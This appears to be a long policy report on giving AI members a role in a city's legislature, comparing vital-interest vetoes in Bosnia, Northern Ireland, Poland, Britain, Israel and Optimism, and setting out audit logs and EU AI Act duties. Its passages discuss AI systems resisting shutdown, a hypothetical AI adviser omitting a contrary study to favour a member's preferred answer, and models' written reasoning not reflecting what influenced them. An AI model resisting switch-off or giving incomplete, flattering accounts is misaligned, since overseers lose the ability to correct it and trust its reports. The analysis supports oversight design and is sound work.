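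Who has to supply the evidence may matter more than how strong it must be. IDAIS would require developers to show convincingly that their systems won't cross the red lines. The post on the OECD site also puts the burden on developers, but says that those building systems based on large language models probably can't meet it in many cases. If the water supplier had to prove that its operator was safe for 20 years, the veto could amount to a ban. If the Review Chamber had to prove that the operator wasn't safe, the supplier could defeat the veto by keeping its test results secret. As a compromise, the supplier could be required to disclose its results and take part in drills, and the chamber would have to show that these revealed a serious risk. The six months shouldn't start until the supplier has complied.

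The chamber also needs a reviewer, or it could call anything irreversible. Colombia has a useful model. If the president vetoes a bill as unconstitutional and the legislature passes it again, the Constitutional Court decides, and its ruling binds the president. Bulmer explains that absolute vetoes are more common on constitutional grounds than on policy grounds because no majority, however large, can make an unconstitutional bill constitutional, so the remedy is to change the bill or the constitution.

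Irreversible harm is similar, since a two-thirds vote of the Assembly can't bring back operators who have retired. The draft for the city therefore lets the Assembly overcome the veto by changing the measure, but not by simply voting again. The parallel is imperfect because a court reviewing a law's constitutionality compares two texts, while a court reviewing a survival veto has to judge a forecast, and forecasts go out of date. A new review every two years would keep one mistaken forecast from blocking a good measure indefinitely.

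Judges would need engineers to advise them. If those engineers relied on the same AI system as the two chambers, the review could repeat the error it was meant to catch.

### Refusal can also be irreversible

If the city's old treatment plant is failing, refusing the handover could lead to poisonings that a better operator would have prevented. Sunstein (2003) argues that a strong precautionary principle, one that forbids any step with a risk of significant harm, is paralysing because inaction creates risks too. Similarly, a country that burns less coal to limit climate change may rely more on nuclear power, which has its own irreversible dangers.

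In the water example, waiting a year was worth 20. Suppose the delay also carries a 10% chance that the old plant fails in a way the AI operator would have prevented, causing a loss of 100. Waiting is then worth 20 − 10 = 10, the same as acting immediately. If the chance is any higher, the city shouldn't wait.

The charter could require the chamber, whenever it suspends a measure, to publish an estimate of the harm from blocking it and, within 60 days, to propose a version it could accept. The Assembly would then have to vote on that version. This would make it harder to use the veto simply to obstruct, but it wouldn't guarantee a solution, because the Assembly could vote no. If the charter instead let the chamber enact its own version, the chamber could use a power meant to prevent harm to make law alone.

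A suspension that lapses is a simpler safeguard. If the chamber doesn't convince the reviewer within six months, the measure takes effect, so a mistaken veto delays it by six months instead of 20 years. But some dangers won't become clearer in that time, and for those the Assembly can just wait out the suspension. The charter's drafters have to decide whether they would rather risk delaying a safe measure or allowing a harmful one. For a risk that could destroy the city's only water supply, a longer suspension may be justified.

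The charter should also exempt measures from the survival veto if they return control to humans. Otherwise a chamber could argue that switching off the AI operator threatened irreversible harm to residents who depended on it. That might be true late in the contract, but using the veto to protect the operator would entrench the dependence that the veto was supposed to prevent.

### Harm that never comes to a vote

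The city could lose its operators without passing any bill. A manager could stop hiring trainees to save money, and in 20 years the result would be much the same as under the handover. A private company could also build a dangerous AI system without asking either chamber.

*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) proposes vetoes at decision points outside legislatures to address the military use of AI research. Universities, funders and other institutions could halt the transfer or deployment of research when there is a credible risk of weaponisation or other abuse, but inquiry and publication would remain free. Predefined thresholds would trigger the veto, and a group would make the decision. There would also be an appeal procedure and protection against retaliation.

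The city could adapt this by letting the Review Chamber suspend executive decisions under the same narrow trigger. For example, the executive could be required to notify the chamber of any contract that gives an AI system control of an essential service, or any staffing cut that leaves fewer than a set number of trained operators. This would close the most obvious gap, but it would not constrain a developer in another country.

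Sahoo and colleagues support their proposal with a toy model, which provides little evidence. When six institutions share responsibility under the model's default settings, only about 13% of that responsibility is enforceable. With a veto, the figure is 100%, because the model defines it that way. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that hostile actors could capture a real veto body and that researchers still need to study actual veto decisions.

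### Who should hold the veto?

The simplest arrangement gives the survival veto to humans only, as in the draft for the city. Voters or appointing bodies would then know whom to blame for a bad refusal. The humans might miss a danger that an AI member could see, so the charter could let any five AI members file a written warning and require the humans to vote on it within two weeks. This keeps most of the benefit of AI analysis without letting AI members block anything. The warning procedure works less well if the humans can't understand the warning, since they would have to trust it or ignore it.

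If the whole Review Chamber held the veto and needed 31 votes to use it, the 30 AI members and one human could suspend any measure that plausibly fitted the trigger. The reviewer could end a bad suspension, but six months is a long time to delay an urgent measure. Requiring at least 10 human votes among the 31 would reduce this danger.

The charter could also let either chamber use the veto. A majority of the Assembly hardly needs it, because it can already vote a measure down, so the change would matter only if a minority, such as 40 of the 100 members, could use the veto. Giving it to both chambers would stop more dangerous measures but also suspend more harmless ones. If each chamber would stop 70% of dangerous measures and wrongly suspend 5% of harmless ones, and they judged independently, together they would stop 91% and wrongly suspend almost 10%. That may be acceptable when a suspension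 lapses quickly, but a permanent veto would do serious damage by blocking so many harmless measures.

Sahoo and colleagues would give authority to the people most exposed to the harm. In their design, a body that governs surveillance systems would include representatives of the communities under surveillance, with the same decision-making power as the technical experts. For the water system, this could mean a panel of residents chosen by lot. They would have a strong reason to take the risk seriously, but they would also benefit from lower bills, and anyone representing residents not yet born could only guess what those residents would want.

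Some people might want AI members to have a veto over measures that threaten their own existence. This would make sense only if the AI members had interests that deserved protection, and the veto's scope would still depend on what counts as a threat. Alexander and Simon distinguish between an off-switch and a kill-switch. An off-switch stops an AI system but saves its state and its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) so that someone can restart it later, while a kill-switch destroys it. They argue that even if some future AI systems had a legal right to continue existing, US law would allow a mandatory off-switch, because suspension, like quarantine, restricts liberty without ending existence.

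In Alexander and Simon's scheme, a specialised AI system without legal personhood would monitor other AI systems and suspend dangerous ones. A board of humans and AI persons would then review each case, and an agent would speak for the suspended system. They suggest that the government might have to justify every extension, since an endless suspension would amount to deletion. Permanent deletion would be possible only as a punishment after a trial, under a higher burden of proof.

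If the city followed this reasoning, AI members could not veto a measure to switch them off, or to switch off a failing water operator, as long as the city kept a complete copy. Deleting every copy would be irreversible, but a court hearing would suit that case better than a veto in the Review Chamber, where the AI members would be judging their own case. Keeping a copy also has risks, because someone could steal or restart it. Alexander and Simon's claim that a suspended system endangers nobody is true only while that doesn't happen.

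Alexander and Simon don't think that current language models qualify as persons, so on their view today's AI members would have no such right. But they offer a practical reason to consider the protection for more advanced systems. A system that expects to be restarted has less to lose from being switched off, so it may be less likely to resist. It would have little reason to trust the promise of a restart if the Assembly could repeal the protection by a simple majority the following week.

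## How have vetoes reserved for vital interests worked in practice?

The city's draft survival veto relies on the Review Chamber to use it only for real dangers, and on a court to recognise when a claimed danger is only an excuse. Several institutions have tried parts of this design.

### Bosnia: a court decides whether the harm is real

Bosnia and Herzegovina's constitution, part of the 1995 peace agreement that ended its war, recognises Bosniaks, Croats and Serbs as "constituent peoples". Each has five of the 15 seats in the upper house, the House of Peoples. According to the country's parliament, a majority of one people's delegates can declare a proposed decision "destructive to the vital national interest" of that people, so three delegates are enough to start a veto. The decision then needs a majority of the voting delegates from each people.

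When one people's delegates in Bosnia and Herzegovina invoke the veto, the other peoples' delegates can contest it. A commission with one member from each people then has five days to find a solution. If it fails, the case goes to the Constitutional Court, which must review it "for procedural regularity", according to the court's *Jurisdiction under Article IV(3)(f) of the Constitution of BiH*. In practice the judges also consider whether the measure would really harm the people that invoked the veto. In *Unblocking the Parliamentary Assembly*, the court calls this task atypical because it brings judges so close to legislating.

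The Constitutional Court of Bosnia and Herzegovina lists 12 rulings on such vetoes from 2004 to 2017. It upheld only two, both in 2004, and rejected eight. It found that the other two concerned procedural steps it had no power to review. One of the successful vetoes was against a higher education law that allowed institutions to use only one or two of the three official languages, which the court found unfair to Croats. In several later cases, it found no provision that put one people at a disadvantage.

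A rejected veto delays a measure, which can then pass under the ordinary rules. The court ruled on an election law about ten weeks after the date on the proposal, and on a conflict-of-interest law after about four months. A delay of this length can do harm. In 2013 Bosniak delegates used the veto against the urgent procedure for a law on personal identification numbers. According to the BiH Dayton Project, a blog on Bosnian politics, the previous law had been struck down, so parents could not get numbers for newborn children, and the long wait for a new law led to mass protests. The court eventually ruled that it could not review the choice of an urgent procedure.

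These rulings don't show what share of all vetoes was justified, since the court reviews only those that another people contests. Still, its record suggests that a reviewer can reject weak claims without rejecting every claim.

Ten of the 12 cases concerned Bosniak interests and two concerned Croat interests. None concerned Serb interests, probably because Serb politicians have an easier way to block laws. Ten of the 14 lower-house members from Republika Srpska, the mainly Serb part of the country, can stop any law by voting against it. They don't have to claim harm, and no court reviews their reasons. Similarly, if the city's AI members kept an absolute veto under concurrent passage, they would have little reason to use a survival veto that a court could overturn, because they could block the measure by voting no.

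Bosnia's two regional constitutions list the subjects that count as vital interests, but each also lets two-thirds of a people's delegates add any other subject. Željko Komšić, a member of the national presidency, asked the Constitutional Court to strike down such provisions, arguing that they let the constituent peoples block whatever they want, as Avaz's *Komšić urges Constitutional Court that provisions on vital interest be declared unconstitutional* reports. He also objected that only the constituent peoples have this power, although Bosnia's Jews, Roma and other minorities may have vital interests too.

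### Northern Ireland: a veto on any subject

Northern Ireland's Assembly is divided mainly between unionists, who want to remain in the United Kingdom, and nationalists, who want a united Ireland. Under the *Northern Ireland Act 1998*, any 30 members could sign a "petition of concern" to make a vote require "cross-community support". A measure has this support if majorities of both unionists and nationalists vote for it, or if 60% of all voting members do, including at least 40% of each group. Just over 60% of either group can therefore defeat a measure by voting against it.

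Northern Ireland's petition of concern was meant to protect each community from the other, but the 1998 rule didn't limit it to any subject or require members to explain the harm they feared. The Northern Ireland Assembly counted 33 petitions in the 2007–11 term, and The Detail's *Stormont's petition of concern used 115 times in five years* reports 115 in the 2011–16 term.

The 115 petitions affected fewer decisions than their number suggests. They concerned 31 bills and motions, and 84% of them concerned just 14 pieces of legislation. Schwartz (2014) points out in *Petitions of Concern* that members often tabled a separate petition against each amendment to the same bill. The Assembly still passed 86 laws between 2007 and Schwartz's study, only 15 fewer than the Scottish Parliament, which has no such veto.

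The bigger problem was that members often used the petition for purposes other than protecting a community's vital interests. The Democratic Unionist Party (DUP) signed 86 of the 115 petitions. It could sign 82 of them alone because it was the only party with more than 30 seats. In November 2015 it used a petition to block same-sex marriage after members had voted in favour by 53 to 52. Sinn Féin and the Social Democratic and Labour Party (SDLP), the two main nationalist parties, each signed 29. Many petitions concerned welfare reform, which affects both communities. Members also used petitions to protect three of the five politicians found guilty of misconduct from September 2012 onwards from any sanction.

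In 2017 the Assembly shrank from 108 members to 90, but the petition threshold stayed at 30, and no party has reached it alone since. agendaNi's *Unionists veto EU observer status motion* reports that no petition succeeded between November 2015 and January 2026. The higher relative threshold probably helps explain this, but the Assembly also didn't function for about five of those years. In March 2022, the DUP wanted to stop a bill supporting schools that educate Catholic and Protestant children together, but it needed signatures from other parties. The Ulster Unionist Party (UUP) opposed the bill but refused to sign a petition because its leader thought this would abuse the mechanism. The bill passed by 49 votes to 38, according to the Belfast Telegraph's *Integrated Education Bill passes despite unionist opposition*.

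The UK Parliament added further limits in 2022. The 30 signatories must now come from at least two parties, or include independents, and 30 members must confirm the petition after 14 days. Petitions can no longer block sanctions for misconduct or the first vote on a bill's general principles. The Assembly's own rules were supposed to exclude other matters, such as motions with no legal effect.

But the Assembly was slow to write those rules. In January 2026 unionists used a petition to defeat a non-binding motion on observer status in the European Parliament. The SDLP complained in *O’Toole* (2026) that the rules needed to prevent this were still missing nearly four years after the reform. A committee had proposed them by November 2026, according to the Northern Ireland Assembly's *Assembly Committee on Procedures Brings Forward New Procedures on Petitions of Concern*. The proposed rules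 need cross-community support to pass, so the parties that benefit from the veto can block the limits on it.

The two-party requirement has also proved weak, because two parties from the same community can meet it. In June 2026 a plan to raise the age of criminal responsibility from 10 to 14 stalled after four UUP members signed a DUP petition, according to Head Topics' *Unionist Veto Blocks Plan to Raise Minimum Age of Criminal Responsibility*. In October the DUP threatened to block Sinn Féin's business in the Assembly over a disputed parade, as Love Ballymena's *DUP threatens to block Sinn Féin business at Stormont* (2026) reports.

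The DUP then led a petition against a Sinn Féin bill that would have required a staffing plan for Irish-language schools. The education minister, a DUP member, said he was already doing this work, according to 24-ore's *Projektligji për shkollat në gjuhën irlandeze pritet të bjerë në Stormont*. Republican News' *Unionist veto recalls the Orange state* (2026), a strongly partisan account, reports that three unionist parties defeated the bill. If the petition was partly retaliation for the parade, no rule prevented that, because nobody had to show that the bill would harm unionists.

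Limiting one veto may also push politicians towards another. Ministers in Northern Ireland's government can demand a cross-community vote among themselves, and they did so six times in the 2011–16 term. CAJ (2021), a human rights group in Belfast, found that DUP ministers had already matched that number early in the next full term, and suggested that this veto might be replacing the petition. The city could have the same problem if it restricted the survival veto but let AI systems delay measures in other ways, for example by withholding an analysis the Assembly must receive before voting.

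The newer Stormont Brake has a narrower trigger. Thirty members from at least two parties can ask the UK government to stop certain changes to EU law from applying in Northern Ireland, but only if the change would have a significant and lasting effect on everyday life there. In November 2026 the UK government decided that a DUP request didn't meet the legal threshold, according to 4ni's *Alliance Criticises Failed DUP Stormont Brake Bid* (2026). An outside reviewer could therefore reject the request, which nobody can do with a petition of concern. But the UK government was about to hold a summit with the EU, so it had its own reasons to reject it. A city that wanted its water contract signed would also be a poor judge of whether the contract was dangerous.

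### Poland: a veto for every member

Under the liberum veto, any single deputy in the Sejm, the parliament of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth, could end the session by objecting to a measure, without giving a reason. The objection also cancelled everything else the session had passed. Władysław Siciński's 1652 objection to extending a session is usually regarded as the first use of the full power.

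Nobles supported the veto because they feared that a king could win over a majority. The need for unanimity also gave deputies a reason to negotiate until everyone could accept the result. But of roughly 150 Sejms between 1573 and 1763, about a third passed no laws, mostly because of the veto. During the 30-year reign of Augustus III, only one Sejm passed any.

The number of members needed to block a measure explains much of this. Suppose any one of the 60 members of the city's Review Chamber could block a measure, and each had a 1% chance of doing so for a bad reason. If they acted independently, they would wrongly block about 45% of measures (1 − 0.99⁶⁰).

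A veto for every member is also easy to corrupt. Foreign powers and rival nobles could stop a Sejm by paying one deputy, and Russia and Prussia worked to preserve the rule because it kept their neighbour weak. If a single AI member had a survival veto, an attacker would likewise need to compromise only that system to block a measure.

Deputies sometimes avoided the liberum veto by forming a "confederation", a special assembly that decided by majority. One such assembly abolished the veto in the constitution of 3 May 1791. Poland's neighbours had already taken part of its territory in 1772, and they divided the rest in 1793 and 1795. The veto had made reform much harder, though it wasn't the only cause of the country's weakness.

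### Britain: one exception to a power of delay

The House of Lords is the closest of these cases to the city's plan because it can only delay most bills but has an absolute veto over any bill to "extend the maximum duration of Parliament beyond five years."

Between 1911 and 2004, the House of Commons used the Parliament Acts to pass seven laws without the Lords' consent. They included home rule for Ireland, the trial of suspected Nazi war criminals and a ban on hunting with dogs. The Lords could not permanently veto any of these laws because none extended the life of Parliament.

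The Lords seem never to have used their absolute veto to keep an election on schedule. They agreed to postpone elections during both world wars, so the Parliament elected in 1935 sat until 1945. The veto may still deter governments from proposing extensions that they expect the Lords to reject.

The veto has stayed narrow partly because anyone can read a bill and see whether it extends the five-year limit. But it doesn't cover other threats to democracy. A government that wanted to stay in power could pass a law making it harder for its opponents to vote, and the Lords could only delay it. If the city replaced "loss of a service on which lives depend" with a list of services, the trigger would likewise be easier to apply but wouldn't cover a danger that nobody had thought to list.

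The Commons might also try to get around the veto in two steps, first using the Parliament Acts to delete the exception and then extending its own term. In *Jackson v Attorney General* (2005), most of the judges who considered this thought the law would not allow it, but they didn't have to decide the point because the case was about the hunting ban. A charter could avoid this uncertainty by stating that the Assembly can't change the survival veto by outwaiting the Review Chamber.

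### Israel: a right to ask for time

In 2001 Israel's parliament, the Knesset, created a Commission for Future Generations. Its only commissioner, the retired judge Shlomo Shoham, could give an opinion on bills that would significantly affect people not yet born. He covered areas including the environment, health, education and the economy, but not defence or foreign policy. He could demand information from government bodies and ask for time to prepare an opinion.

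Shoham's power to request time was formally much weaker than a veto, because he had no vote and the Knesset could ignore his advice. But a short delay can be a serious threat to a bill with a deadline, such as a budget, so he could bargain for changes before the final vote.

The Knesset didn't appoint a successor when Shoham's term ended in 2006, and it abolished the commission in 2010. Members complained about its cost and its interference in their work. These reasons are hard to separate. Both were easy to act on because the commission's supporters couldn't stop the Knesset from leaving the post empty, and future generations had no votes. Wales has had a future generations commissioner since 2016 who can review public bodies and make recommendations but can't delay laws. One example doesn't prove that weaker institutions last longer, but an elected body has less reason to abolish an adviser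 that can't delay its laws.

If the Assembly could do what the Knesset did, the city's survival veto might disappear the first time it blocked something popular. Protecting the charter's text wouldn't be enough, because the Assembly could also refuse to fill seats in the Review Chamber or stop paying the court's engineers.

### Optimism: two houses and a set of keys

The Optimism Collective, which governs a network that processes transactions for the Ethereum blockchain, has two houses. In the Token House, people vote in proportion to the OP tokens they own or others have delegated to them. In the Citizens' House, each citizen has one vote, so a rich investor can't get more votes by buying tokens.

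From 2024, the Citizens' House could veto an upgrade to the network's software within a set period after the Token House approved it. This power was broader than a survival veto because citizens didn't have to show that the upgrade threatened irreversible harm. By mid-2025 they had apparently not blocked any upgrade. The record is too short to show whether the threat of a veto improved the upgrades or whether citizens weren't paying much attention.

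In 2025 Optimism began to reorganise the Citizens' House to represent users, applications and blockchains that run on its software. It also moved towards letting upgrades pass automatically unless the houses object. Optimism revises its rules often, so the procedure may have changed since. Automatic approval treats silence as consent, which is risky when a measure is irreversible and voters are busy or can't understand it.

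Software enforces only part of this arrangement. It can record votes and block any upgrade that lacks the right digital keys, but people hold those keys. A Security Council and the Optimism Foundation control upgrades and can act in emergencies. In August 2024, after audits found flaws in a new system for checking withdrawals, the network temporarily returned to relying on approved participants. This was probably sensible, but it shows that a small group could change how the system worked before either house voted.

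The city could similarly require the AI operator to get a key from the Review Chamber before it could control the pumps. The Assembly would then find it harder to ignore a veto than to ignore a court order. But the key wouldn't stop a manager from dismissing the human operators, and somebody would have to be able to override the system if the key was lost during an emergency.

### What kept a veto narrow?

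The table compares the six cases. War, party politics and outside powers also influenced the results, so none of them can be attributed to the veto rule alone.

| Case | Who can block | Limit on subject | Who checks the claim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bosnia's vital-interest veto | A majority of one people's delegates | A people's vital interest, which the national constitution doesn't define | The Constitutional Court, if another people objects | The court upheld 2 of 12 vetoes |
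| Northern Ireland's petition of concern | 30 members, who make cross-community support necessary | None at first; a few exclusions since 2022 | Nobody | 115 petitions in 2011–16, many unrelated to discrimination |
| Poland's liberum veto | One deputy | None | Nobody | About a third of Sejms passed no laws |
| House of Lords' absolute veto | A majority of the Lords | In this comparison, extending Parliament's term | Mostly clear from the bill's text | Apparently never used to refuse an extension |
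| Israel's commissioner | One official, who could only seek delay | Bills affecting future generations, except on defence and foreign policy | The Knesset | Abolished after one term |
| Optimism's Citizens' House | Enough citizens | Software upgrades, among other matters | No separate reviewer of the harm | Apparently no upgrade blocked by mid-2025 |

A clear trigger and an outside reviewer seem to do the most to keep a veto narrow. A clear trigger discourages weak claims, and a reviewer can reject any that are still made. The city's trigger can't be as clear as Britain's because it depends on a forecast, so the quality of the reviewer matters more. A threshold helps if it forces people with different interests to cooperate, but Northern Ireland's experience suggests that counting parties is a poor way to ensure this. If one group held 16 of the 30 human seats in the city's Review Chamber,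 it could start a suspension alone, and only the court could stop it from using suspensions tactically.

One rule proposed in Northern Ireland would stop members from using several petitions to create a chain of 14-day delays. The city's charter should have a similar limit, because the draft lets any five AI members force a vote on a warning, and they could write a new warning every hour. The charter should combine warnings about the same measure and require new evidence before a second vote.

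These cases are imperfect evidence for a veto between humans and AI systems. Ethnic vetoes protect communities whose members share interests and can say when a law harms them. The city's AI members may have no interests of their own, and a collapse of the water system would hurt all residents, including those who supported the handover. The survival veto is meant to protect the whole city, so it can't rely on one group to recognise harm to itself.

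Party politicians sometimes hold back because they fear voters, want future allies or respect an unwritten rule, as when the UUP refused to sign in 2022. An AI member might lack such restraint, or it might follow an instruction to hold back far more consistently than any politician. Token holders who dislike a decision can sell their tokens and leave, but residents can't easily move to another water system.

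Bad vetoes are also easier to identify from past records than good ones, because researchers can count the laws that vetoes stopped but can't observe the disasters they prevented. If the Review Chamber blocked the handover and the human operators kept the water running for 20 years, supporters would credit the veto, and critics would say the AI operator would have done just as well.

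## What must be recorded so that the AI part of a decision can be audited?

Suppose the Assembly avoids a survival veto of the water handover by adding a reserve crew of 40 people who stay trained in case the AI operator fails. Before the final vote, a member who thinks the crew is too expensive asks her AI adviser for a cheaper version. The resulting Amendment 14 cuts the crew to 12, and both chambers approve it. Six years later the operator fails, and the 12 people can't run the system.

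An investigator would want to know where the number 12 came from. By then the member may have left office, her aide may have forgotten the details, and the supplier may have replaced the model several times. Without a record made at the time, nobody could tell whether the AI adviser or a human had made a mistake, or whether someone had misled them both.

### One amendment in the record

The table lists what an auditor would need, with invented entries for Amendment 14.

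| Field | What to keep | Entry for Amendment 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | The exact version, its settings and who ran it | The version in use on 3 March, on the supplier's servers |
| Instructions | Standing instructions and each request | A request for "a cheaper reserve crew that is still safe" |
| Source documents | Full copies, not only titles | The staffing budget and a study of how long operators take to train |
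| Tool use | Searches and calculations, with their results | A search of the city archive, which found a second training study |
| Outputs | Every draft, including rejected ones | A crew of 18, on the basis that training replacements takes 10 months |
| Human edits | Who changed what, and when | An aide changed 18 to 12 |
| Review | Who checked the work and could have stopped it | The same aide, who approved the text after four minutes |
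| Votes | Each member's vote, with human and AI totals | 55 in the Assembly; 34 in the Review Chamber, 28 of them from AI members |
| Conflicts of interest | Financial ties of members, staff, suppliers and the funders of evidence | The company bidding to run the water system paid for the first study |

The investigator could learn from these entries that the adviser proposed 18, not 12, and relied on a study that the bidder had paid for. The adviser didn't mention the second study, which put training at 30 months. The aide then cut the number further, and nobody else checked the change. If the city had kept only the final text and the votes, it would have no record of any of this.

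Ordinary software logs would cover the first half of the table better than the second. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 paper, argues that logs usually capture inputs, outputs, model versions and errors, while many serious failures come from confusion about who was supposed to do what. It proposes recording when authority passes between a person and an AI system, when someone checks or corrects the work, and who is responsible for the final decision. It also proposes comparing the system's declared role with its actual role. With Amendment 14, for example, the adviser's declared role was to draft text, but it also suggested how many people should be able to run the city's water supply.

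In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), one of the paper's two illustrations, a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for wrong advice its chatbot had given a passenger about fares. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The passenger's screenshot made it hard to dispute what the chatbot had told him. The other illustration is an invented hiring process. The extra fields are a reasonable proposal, but neither illustration is evidence that auditors who have them catch more mistakes.

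The review field is easy to fill in badly. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies often point to an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. Better evidence would include a named reviewer, what that person had the authority to decide, and what would make them step in. A four-minute review gives the investigator a reason to question the aide, though it doesn't prove that the aide was careless.

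### How a tamper-evident log works

A record is of little use if someone can quietly change it after the operator fails. A tamper-evident log lets other people detect changes, though it doesn't prevent them.

The basic tool is a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short number. The common SHA-256 function always produces 256 bits. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing "12" to "18" in the text gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 hash. If the city publishes the hash of Amendment 14's record today, anyone who gets the record in six years can compute its hash and check whether the two match.

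Publishing a separate hash for every record would soon become unwieldy. A Merkle tree combines the hashes into one. With eight records, the log joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which gives four new hashes. It repeats this to get two, and then one, called the root. If anyone changes a record, the root changes too.

To check that record 3 is in the log, an auditor doesn't need the other seven records. She computes h₃ from the record itself and asks for three more hashes:

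1. With h₄, she computes H(h₃, h₄), the hash of the second pair.
2. With the hash of the first pair, she computes the hash of records 1 to 4.
3. With the hash of records 5 to 8, she computes the root and compares it with the published one.

Each step doubles the number of records covered, so a proof for a log of n records needs about log₂ n hashes. A log of a million records needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, and a log of a billion needs about 30. With a similar short proof, an auditor can check that today's log still contains everything in last month's log, unchanged and in the same order.

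Certificate Transparency has used this method on a very large scale for more than a decade. Websites prove their identity with digital certificates, which browsers accept from a few trusted companies. In 2011 an intruder broke into one of these companies, DigiNotar in the Netherlands, and created false certificates for Google and other sites. Someone then used the Google certificate to intercept traffic from people in Iran. Ben Laurie, Adam Langley and Emilia Kasper of Google published a specification for public certificate logs in 2013, and major browsers now require proof that such logs have received a certificate before they accept it.

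The logs don't stop a company from issuing a bad certificate, but they make it much harder to hide. In September 2015, Google found an unrequested certificate for its own domain in the logs. Staff at Symantec, another trusted company, had created it during a test.

These logs need people to watch them, because an operator could show the auditor one version and the public another, each with a valid root. Several parties can guard against this by saving the same root and comparing copies. In the city, both chambers, the court and a local newspaper could each keep the weekly root. An official who wanted to rewrite the record of Amendment 14 would then have to change all four copies. If nobody outside the log's operator ever saved a root, the operator could rebuild the entire tree with no visible sign of forgery.

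The city would also need backups, because a hash can show that a record has changed but can't be used to recover the original. In 2021 a single wrong bit, probably from a hardware fault, left a certificate log run by DigiCert unable to match a root hash it had already signed.

### What a perfect log leaves open

A hash proves only that a document hasn't changed since the city logged it, so the bidder's training study could be entirely false and still match its hash. An aide could also log a misleading account of the review. Recording events automatically as they happen reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

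Missing entries are harder to detect than altered ones. Certificate Transparency deals with this by making logging a condition of use, so a certificate that isn't logged won't work in most browsers. The city could likewise forbid the presiding officer to put any amendment to a vote without a receipt from the log. That would record every amendment but not every conversation behind it. If the aide chose the number 12 after asking a chatbot on his own phone, the log would attribute the number to him alone.

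People can also disagree about what a complete and accurate record shows. The adviser opened the second study and didn't cite it. The entries are consistent with three possible explanations: it judged the study outdated, it favoured the answer the member wanted, or the study was too long for it to use properly.

### What EU law requires

*Article 12* of the EU's AI Act requires AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system works, but the article lists detailed contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include at least the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

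Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system and the organisation that uses it must each keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other laws change the period. Article 19 covers providers, and the European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the matching rule for users. A six-month retention period would be useless for investigating a failure in year six of a 20-year contract. The city's duty also covers only the logs it controls, and an adviser that runs on the supplier's servers may leave most of its logs there. The city should therefore require its own copy in the contract and keep it for longer than the measure lasts.

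These duties probably wouldn't apply to an AI adviser that helps write laws. The Act's high-risk category for justice and democracy covers systems that help judges research and apply the law, and systems meant to influence elections, referendums or how people vote in them. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* gives many examples, but none involves drafting a law or voting on one in a legislature. The nearest is a tool that monitors which amendments elected officials submit, and the Commission puts it outside the election category. *Intentionality Unlocked*, from the democracy-support group EPD, also presents the category as a protection for elections.

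If the city were in the EU, a chatbot that persuaded residents to support the handover in a referendum would be high-risk, but one that persuaded the Assembly probably wouldn't be, although the Assembly makes the decision. An AI system that helped the court interpret the evidence in a survival veto case would also be high-risk, but the systems that gave the two chambers the same evidence probably wouldn't be.

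The water operator could be covered separately, because another high-risk category includes safety components in the water supply. According to the Council of the EU's *Outcome of the European Parliament's first reading* (2026), the 2026 amendments limit these components to systems intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A system meant only to improve efficiency doesn't qualify. An AI system that detects contamination would therefore be covered, but one that only cuts the pumps' electricity use might not be.

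This reading isn't final. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) state that they aren't binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. An AI member with a counted vote would also be so unusual that the Act's categories may not have been written with one in mind.

Even for systems that clearly count as high-risk, the duties start later than the original law intended. The EU postponed them because technical standards and national supervision were running late. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives 27 July 2026 as the date the amending regulation took effect. The adopted text from the Council of the EU (2026) sets these dates:

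- 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, which include courts, elections and water supply.
- 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.
- 2 August 2030 for older systems intended for public authorities. Other older systems have to comply only if their design changes significantly after the relevant start date.

A city that bought its systems before December 2027 could therefore run them for more than two years without these duties. Its charter would need its own logging rules, whatever the Act eventually covers.

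### Disclosure in the European Parliament

Since April 2024, European Parliament staff have had to label work they did with AI, and they may not put sensitive information into public AI tools. But elected members don't have to disclose AI use in an amendment, question or speech, according to The Next Web's *The European Parliament is building its own AI*.

Committee chairs in the European Parliament asked for guidelines on AI use after seeing amendments that cited non-existent laws. According to AGI's *Metsola mette in guardia gli eurodeputati* (2026), Chiocchetti, the secretary-general, said in November that the new guidelines would reach the Parliament's leaders "very soon". Under these guidelines, people would be asked to disclose AI use, keep sensitive material out of public tools, and check everything before sending it on. Guidelines may not be enough to bind members, though. TechCentral.ie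 notes that the Parliament may have to change its Rules of Procedure, which would involve its constitutional affairs committee.

Italy's Chamber of Deputies has considered a narrower rule. Draft guidelines described in Il Sole 24 Ore's *Human oversight and content creators always remaining responsible for content* would require disclosure only when AI significantly affected material meant for external use. Deputies would not have to label text in which AI had only corrected the spelling, but they would presumably judge for themselves what was significant.

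Labels are easy to add and better than nothing, but they aren't an audit record. About 2,100 people at the European Parliament, roughly 20% of its staff, already use AI every day. If most amendments eventually carry the same label, readers will learn little from it. A label on Amendment 14 wouldn't show the bidder's study or the aide's edit. Chiocchetti's own standard is much higher. He wants anyone reading a new regulation to be able to trace who made the decision and hold them to account.

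The Parliament is also building a platform, EPGenAI Hub, that offers several models, some of them running on its own computers. Such a platform could record AI use without relying on members to report it. But members who don't want the administration to know what they asked could go back to a private chatbot. They might have honest reasons, such as looking for weaknesses in their own party's bill.

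In its November resolution on AI, the Parliament also proposed adding a right to "algorithmic transparency" to the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*. This would mean clearer information about how automated systems make or influence decisions. If adopted, it could eventually give citizens a stronger claim to see such records.

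### Is a model's written reasoning evidence?

Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer. For Amendment 14, these might include a sentence like "the second study is more recent, but the member wants savings". That sentence would be very useful to an investigator, but its absence would prove much less, because models don't always write down what influenced them.

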